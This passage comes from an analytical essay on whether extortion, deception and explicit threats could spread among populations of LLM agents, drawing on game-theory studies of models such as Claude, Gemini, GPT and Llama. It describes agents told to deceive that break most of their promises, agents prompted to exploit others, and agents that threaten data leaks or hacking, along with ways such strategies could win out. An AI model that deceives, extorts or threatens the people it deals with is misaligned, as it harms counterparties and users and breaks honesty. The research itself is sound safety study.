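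| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | 1.89 | 1.30 | M = 2 |
| GPT-4o | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | 2.82 | 1.61 | M = 8 |

Claude plays Forgiver, a strategy that defects only after being exploited. Gemini plays something close to win-stay, lose-shift; GPT-4o plays grim trigger; and Llama plays a form of generous tit for tat. GPT-5's strategy falls between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift.

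Two players who use the same one of these strategies each earn 3 from the other, more than the extortioner earns from either of them. The extortioner could therefore out-earn them only in a small population, as with the classic strategies. Pal and colleagues found that all five models used partner strategies in the endless game.

This result is less robust if the game can end. When each round had a 1 percent chance of being the last, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama were still Nash equilibria, as partner strategies must be. Against Forgiver, for example, an opponent who always defects gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. That averages exactly 3, so in an endless game he does no better than by cooperating. But with even a small chance of the game ending, getting the 5 first makes defecting better.

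The strategies also changed with the wording of the prompt. Llama switched to grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round, even when that probability was only 1 percent.

Pal and colleagues then added an instruction to exploit the other agent as much as possible. All five models switched to always defecting rather than using an extortion strategy, though GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the first round.

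Against some fixed opponents, plain defection would earn slightly more than strong extortion. It would earn 3 against Claude's original strategy and 2.18 against Gemini's. But an opponent who adapts would soon stop cooperating with a defector, and extortion is designed to prevent that.

Instructions to be kind had the opposite effect. Four of the models cooperated unconditionally when told to "be a saint". The strong extortioner would earn 3.73 against each of them, more than they would earn against each other, so it could spread among them in a population of any size.

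### Differences between 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. In games that test cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The opponents Affonso names include tit for tat, grim trigger and players who always cooperate or always defect, but no extortioner. The models' responses to an opponent's last move still give some idea of what she would face:

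| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

If Claude Opus 4.6 kept to these two rates in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner with χ = 2 would earn 0.28 per round against it, while someone who always cooperated would earn 1.78. Claude's strategy would be unbending, so an extortioner with a higher χ would earn even less. Against GPT-5 Nano, both the extortioner and the cooperator would earn almost nothing.

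Pal and colleagues had found that the same Llama model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Affonso's prompts showed the full history and stated the number of rounds, and the rates in the table combine several games. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so a strategy measured in one setting may not be a fixed trait of the model.

Cooperation fell between generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose between generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The figures for the most advanced models are less precise, because Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Those models also played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones played against each other too.

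### Selection among strategies that models write

Several researchers have applied selection to language-model agents, but none included a strategy designed to extort, so their simulations don't directly test whether extortioners would spread. The hostile agents were defectors, deceivers, or players using strategies that a model wrote when asked to be aggressive.

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) used Willis and colleagues' method to have four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language and turned them into programs. The prompts took three forms: a direct request, a request followed by self-criticism and rewriting, and a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) repeated the exercise with models from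 four Chinese companies, but used a single model to write all the programs.

Zúñiga Bolívar ran each simulation 500 times with a population of 12 agents. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, until all 12 had the same attitude. Copying spread an attitude rather than a particular strategy, because an aggressive agent used one of 25 aggressive strategies, chosen at random, in each match. If one of these was an effective extortion strategy, selection couldn't favour it over the other 24.

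With four agents of each kind at the start, every attitude would take over a third of the time by chance alone. The table shows how often aggression took over in some of the cases, along with the average payoffs:

| Model and prompt | Aggressive earns from own kind | Aggressive earns from cooperative | Cooperative earns from aggressive | Aggression takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, direct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
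| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewritten | 2.43 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 23% |
| GLM-5.1, scenario | 1.54 | 2.12 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 1.29 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 24% |

When the models were asked directly, most of their aggressive strategies didn't achieve an unequal split. Claude's aggressive strategies earned no more from cooperative opponents than those opponents earned. GLM's scenario strategies came closer to extortion, with a surplus nearly seven times their opponents', but that ratio is an average and doesn't show that any single strategy enforces it.

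Claude's rewritten strategies took hardly any more than their opponents did, but they succeeded more often because, unlike extortioners, they largely cooperated with each other. Even so, aggressive strategies took over less often than expected by chance whenever the population started evenly divided and nobody made mistakes.

In the May study, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the August study, it was the most common in six, and the neutral attitude was the most common in the other six. Neutral and cooperative strategies usually cooperated almost fully with each other, so chance often determined which became more common. When Zúñiga Bolívar used another model to rewrite about a tenth of the August programs, cooperation became the most common outcome in nine combinations instead of six.

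Aggression did much better when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. It then took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs in the May study and 55 to 80 percent in the August one. Without selection, it would take over in 67 percent of runs, so selection favoured aggression in some cases and opposed it in others.

Twelve agents is still a small population. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that newer language models produced worse outcomes for the group when Willis and colleagues extended their method to hundreds of agents and used a different process for copying strategies. It isn't clear whether the larger population or the different copying process explains the contrast.

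### Selection among the models themselves

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) copied whole agents instead of written strategies. Most of their tournaments began with 24 players, two for each of ten classic strategies and two for each of two language models. After each of the five phases, each kind's numbers changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average, so small advantages grew quickly.

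| Chance of ending after each round | Version of the models | Most common players at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Older | Win-stay, lose-shift (6), grim trigger (5) |
| 10% | Newer | Bayesian program (7), OpenAI model (3) |
| 25% | Older | Tit for tat (3), almost no change |
| 25% | Newer | No change |
| 75% | Newer | Gemini (16), suspicious tit for tat (8) |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | Newer | Bayesian program (4), generous tit for tat (4) |

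The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to it. Suspicious tit for tat defects on the first move and then plays tit for tat. None of the ten classic strategies was an extortioner.

Gemini won in the very short games by simply defecting. It cooperated in only 2 percent of rounds, while the OpenAI model cooperated in 96 percent and died out. With these payoffs, cooperating isn't worthwhile, even against grim trigger, unless the chance of another round is at least one half, and here it was one quarter.

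A seventh tournament had 20 players, four each of Gemini, Claude, an OpenAI model, the Bayesian program and a random player. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six players each, Claude with five and the OpenAI model with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences of one or two players could easily be due to chance.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the replicator equation, so its population had no fixed size. The simulation represents users gradually switching to better-performing models. It started with equal shares of six agents, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and ran for 1,000 steps. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points and designated none as an extortioner or deceiver.

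They tested the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, and scaled the payoffs so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant full cooperation. In one-off games, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as selection removed the few agents that still cooperated. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on did best against the final populations, averaging 0.97 across the four games, while GPT-4o and a small Qwen model did worst.

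Selection therefore favoured cooperation once players could respond to each other's past moves, as the theory predicts for large populations. But the rise to 0.99 doesn't show that the surviving agents could resist an extortioner, since they never played against one.

### Deceivers instead of extortioners

Two other studies did include hostile agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs that could read each other's code before playing. All the agents used the same model, Kimi-K2, but each was told either to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped.

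The researchers measured what each type of agent earned against the others and put the results into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types could each keep out the others once they were common enough, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that maximised their payoffs always took over. The deceptive agents didn't earn much more than their opponents in either game, so they didn't represent extortioners well.

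Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, examined whether messages help such deceivers. Their agents all used Gemma-3-12B and were instructed to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Each pair played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. In some games the players could send each other messages.

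The deceivers usually promised to cooperate and broke 84 percent of those promises. The other agents almost always kept theirs, which helped them treat an accidental defection as a mistake and return to cooperation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also applied the replicator equation to 2,000 random resamples of their games to see how certain the outcome was. With messages, a population made up entirely of benevolent agents was stable in 70 percent of the resamples, and the deceivers died out. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 percent and an all-deceiver population in 26 percent. These last two figures add up to more than 100 because some resamples had more than one stable outcome.

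Messages had the opposite effect in a game where four players maintained a shared resource. With messages, a lone deceiver's earnings rose from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while those of each of the three benevolent agents fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Players in this game can't stop cooperating with only the deceiver, as they could in the prisoner's dilemma, because anyone who stops contributing also hurts the players who kept their promises.

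## Which assumptions hold for large numbers of AI agents

The simulated populations of language models mostly had one or two dozen members. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large fraction of humanity to have personal assistants, and even more agents to work independently of any one person. In the population models, extortion would not survive at that scale, because a lone newcomer earns more than extortioners once the population size M exceeds 1 + χ. In a population of a million, extortioners would need a χ of about a million to prevent this, and the newcomer would then lose almost nothing by refusing to be extorted. This argument assumes that each agent counts as a separate player.

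### What counts as one player

In Hilbe and colleagues' model, each player has her own strategy, competes with every other player and never plays against herself. Nothing in a population of AI agents fits this description exactly.

A model can have many running copies, called instances, but they don't choose their strategies separately, and they all change at once when the developer updates the model. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many agents to run on a small number of similar models, although it notes that new developers have recently built competitive models cheaply. If each company counts as one player, the population size M could be below ten. A population that small would seem to favor extortioners, but this advantage may not hold because a company's agents can meet copies of themselves.

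Suppose two companies supply equal numbers of agents. One company's agents extort with χ = 2, and the other's play win-stay, lose-shift. Let r be the share of an agent's games that it plays against its own copies. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs are:

| r | Extortioners earn | Win-stay, lose-shift agents earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
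| 17% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 1.21 |

The extortionate company is ahead only if r, the share of its agents' dealings that are with each other, is below about 17 percent. If the agents of two companies meet at random, r is 50 percent and extortion fails. But if one company's agents only sell and the other's only buy, r is zero. So the number of companies matters less than how often a company's agents deal with each other. This is an inference from the model, and r will vary from market to market.

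Users can also change a model's behavior through its instructions, as when Pal and colleagues told five models to exploit their opponents. If users copy successful instructions from each other, the relevant population is the users. M is then large, each user's agent rarely plays against itself, and the results for large populations apply more directly.

The payoffs would also change if agents could recognise their own copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that systems built on the same model may find it easier to reason about each other. If the extortionate company's agents cooperated among themselves and extorted everyone else, they would average 1.42 at r = 50 percent, against 1.21 for their rivals. Adami and Hintze thought that such an advantage wouldn't last, because others could fake the tag that extortioners use to recognise each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose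 giving agents cryptographically signed credentials to establish trust. This suggests that the same technology could make an extortioner's tag much harder to fake. It could also help victims identify the extortioner, if they can see the tag.

### What developers and users reward

AI agents face selection first in training, which favours whatever the objective rewards, and again when developers and users keep, copy or discard the finished agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that selecting agents for their performance relative to others could favour spite and aggression, because one agent's loss becomes another's gain. It leaves open whether agents rewarded this way are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their absolute results.

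The donation game suggests an answer. Score each agent by its own payoff minus w times its opponent's. If w = 0, only its own results count, and if w = 1, only its margin over the opponent counts. In a large population of win-stay, lose-shift agents, the residents and two possible newcomers would score:

| w | Residents | Extortionate newcomer (χ = 2) | All D newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
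| 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 2.00 |

Defectors can invade once w is above 0.2, but extortioners can invade only once it is above 0.73. Rewarding agents for beating their opponents therefore undermines cooperation, but it favours plain defection over extortion.

But opponents that adapt to raise their own payoffs would stop cooperating with a defector, whose margin would fall to zero, and would give in to the extortioner, whose margin would be 1.14. If the opponents are also scored on their margins, though, giving in helps them only if χ is below 1/w, so at w = 1 they would refuse every extortioner.

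Even a ranking by absolute scores can reward a model for hurting its opponents, because the correction for small populations that Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen derived applies here too. If three models play only each other, the ranking works as if w were 0.5. With 25 models, w would be only about 0.04.

Rewarding absolute results discourages extortion between agents of the same kind, but it can encourage extortion of outsiders. A user choosing a buying agent cares about what it gets from sellers, and if sellers give in, an extortionate agent gets 2.29 where a fair one gets 2. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They also say that agents with a record of useful work could charge more and attract more partners, which would discourage extortion. Both they and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describe exploitation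 as a risk to prepare for, but neither claims to have observed selection for extortion among deployed agents.

The outcome also depends on which agents selection starts with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 percent among Claude agents, declined from about 70 percent among GPT-4 agents, and was often below 60 percent among Gemini agents.

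### Which side adapts more slowly

When two separate populations interact, the Red King effect can favour the one that changes its strategy more slowly. AI agents act quickly but may not change their strategies quickly.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) treats these two speeds separately. In the model, one firm's software reacts almost at once to a rival's price, but the firm rarely changes the software's rule. The rival changes its price less often and considers only its current profit. The software can undercut any price cut before the rival can respond, so the rival does better by keeping its price high. The first firm can then earn more than its share of what the two would make by colluding.

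If the firm commits to a slow-changing rule but can't react faster than its rival, prices still rise, but the rival gets most of the benefit. If the firm has both the rule and the faster reactions, it can coerce even a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and learns in small steps. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a learning rival quickly settled on the prices the first firm wanted. Unlike ZD extortion in the donation game, this coercion harms people outside the pair, since consumers can end up worse off than if the firms had colluded.

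By inference, an AI agent whose model and instructions stay fixed could be in the first firm's position when it deals with people. It responds within seconds, while its customers gradually learn which offers it accepts. The positions are reversed when an agent that adapts during a conversation deals with a company whose refund policy changes once a year. Older software may adapt even more slowly, but it benefits only if its fixed rule rewards cooperation, since a program that always cooperates would be easy to exploit.

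Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) show in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* that slow learning can be a disadvantage. They model pricing as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging a high price. Each firm's algorithm gradually changes how often it cooperates, but it can't respond to the other's last move, so both algorithms eventually defect. The firms choose how fast their algorithms learn to maximise their profits while the algorithms learn.

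If T − R is at least as large as P − S, each firm always gains by learning faster. The donation game meets this condition because both differences equal c. If P − S is larger, a firm can gain by learning more slowly. With R = 8, S = −3, T = 9 and P = −1, for example, a firm did best by learning about 9 percent more slowly than its rival. The slow-evolving hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' model had a further advantage, because their strategies could reward and punish.

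### Partners who change their names

An extortioner must meet the same victim repeatedly and recognise him each time. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, deployers can easily create and destroy agents. Tomašev and colleagues discuss both easily obtained identifiers for disposable agents and lasting identifiers for agents that need a track record.

Suppose that after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another, and a 25 percent chance that one of the agents has been replaced or has changed its name. The chance of another round between agents that recognise each other is then 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5 percent. By Ichinose and Masuda's formula, an extortioner with χ = 2 can enforce its split only if this chance is at least 71 percent, so it can no longer do so. With χ = 10, 42 percent is enough. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance is above 33 percent. As turnover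 rises, mild extortion therefore becomes impossible first, while greedier extortion remains possible almost until cooperation between repeat partners breaks down too.

Agents could instead rely on records of how a new partner has treated others, but this worked poorly in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. On a scale where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the average payoff fell from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 when partners changed every round but could see each other's recent history. It was 0.23 when the history also covered how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

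The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. An agent could therefore do better by changing its name than by building a good record.

Copying can have the opposite effect from renaming. If all of a company's instances share what they learn about another company's model, the two companies are in effect playing one long game, even if no two instances meet twice. An extortioner would then only need to recognise which model it was facing. This is an inference, and it assumes that the model behaves consistently across instances.

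Copying also weakens the link between how much a strategy earns and how common it becomes, because a company can deploy more agents however little they earn. Tomašev and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one actor creates many false identities to claim more than a fair share of resources. Extortioners who recognise each other must make up about 42 percent of a large population to overtake win-stay, lose-shift, and a company with enough money could reach that share by paying for more agents.

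### When the threat is explicit

A ZD extortioner punishes her victim only by defecting, which saves her 1 in that round. The victim can guarantee himself at least P by always defecting. The extortioner's strategy needn't contain anything that looks like a threat. Banning explicit threats might not stop similar pressure in markets, since *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can rise above competitive levels even when neither seller's algorithm encodes a threat.

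A ransomware attacker, by contrast, can leave a victim far worse off than if the two had never interacted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives examples of agents that threaten to reveal private information or to hack another system and limit its resources.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose two players who leave each other alone both get 0, the same as P in the donation game. A threatener demands 2 from everyone she meets. If the other player refuses, she pays 1 to make him lose 5. Yielders always pay and refusers never do. Threateners also refuse each other's demands, and both then carry out their threats. The player in each row earns:

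| | Against a threatener | Against a yielder | Against a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener | −6 | 2 | −1 |
| Yielder | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuser | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Small populations still favour the aggressor. A lone threatener among refusers loses 1 per match, while each refuser loses an average of 5/(M − 1). She is ahead if M is below 6, or in general if

M < 1 + harm to the victim / cost to the threatener.

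The ratio of the damage an attack does to the attacker's own loss now plays the role of χ. If that ratio is 1,000, the threatener stays ahead in populations of up to 1,000, even if nobody ever gives in to her threats. Scoring agents on their margins has the same effect in a population of any size. With the payoffs in the table, carrying out threats against refusers improves a threatener's score when w is above 0.2.

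Threateners and yielders can coexist in a large population, just as extortioners and All C players can. Here the population settles at one threatener for every two yielders, and everyone averages −0.67. But this depends on threateners fighting each other. If they leave each other alone, they replace the yielders completely and earn 0. A new yielder would then earn −2 and a new refuser −5, so neither could invade.

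A population of ZD extortioners is never as secure as a population of threateners can be, because cooperating with an extortioner raises a player's payoff. Giving in to a threatener only avoids a larger loss, so such threats don't help a population escape from defection the way extortion can.

The side that adapts more slowly still has the advantage. If threateners keep their strategy while victims from a separate population adapt, the victims learn to give in. Threateners learn to stop threatening if they are the ones adapting and the victims keep refusing.

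### Whether threats are believable

The table assumes that threateners always follow through, although doing so lowers their payoff by 1 and gains them nothing in that match. Bluffers, who threaten but never act, would get 0 against refusers instead of −1, so selection would favour bluffing wherever refusers were present.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda for research on how to avoid conflict between very powerful AI systems. Its section on credibility stresses that threats, like contracts and peace settlements, depend on whether others believe an agent will do what it says. Commitments to refuse extortion also depend on this.

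Threateners could build a reputation for following through. *Making an Example* (2020) models a version of this that supports cooperation, in which punishers give up some of their payoff to advertise that they have punished a defector, and some defectors respond by cooperating with the punishers. An extortioner could advertise in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* considers this less practical in many cases, because she would have to carry out her threats at a loss to herself and then escape punishment for them.

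AI agents might also make binding commitments that people can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware would work better if attackers could guarantee to restore the data after payment. It adds that this ability could also help agents defend against threats.

### A policy of never yielding

A victim loses little by refusing a very greedy ZD extortioner, but can lose far more by refusing an explicit threat. In the example, a victim who refuses loses 5 instead of 2, and a threatener who can do more damage can increase that loss without demanding more.

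Refusers therefore do worse than yielders whenever threateners are present, although refusers keep threateners out of a population where yielders are rare. When there are no threateners, yielders can increase by random drift. Once yielders make up more than a third of a large population, threats become profitable again.

The result reverses if threateners can identify refusers in advance and leave them alone. Refusers then earn 0 from everyone, while yielders still lose 2 to each threatener, so selection favours refusing. Never yielding therefore works best when others can see the policy before they make a threat. Lasting identities and public commitments would help threateners recognise refusers, while disposable names would make this harder.

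Visibility doesn't help against a threatener who has already committed to the threat, or one who gains from harming competitors. If each side tries to commit first, both may end up committed to a conflict neither wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this a commitment race, and warns that false alarms can also trigger automated commitments with no person able to intervene.

Refusing extortion could be more worthwhile when many agents run on the same model. In the population models, a refuser bears the whole loss from resisting, while everyone else shares the protection. A developer whose agents make up a large share of the potential victims would keep much more of that benefit, and attackers could learn from a few of these agents that the rest won't give in either. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the developer bears the loss when a threat is carried out. In practice,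 the loss may fall on a user whose files are destroyed, while the developer and its other customers benefit from the protection.
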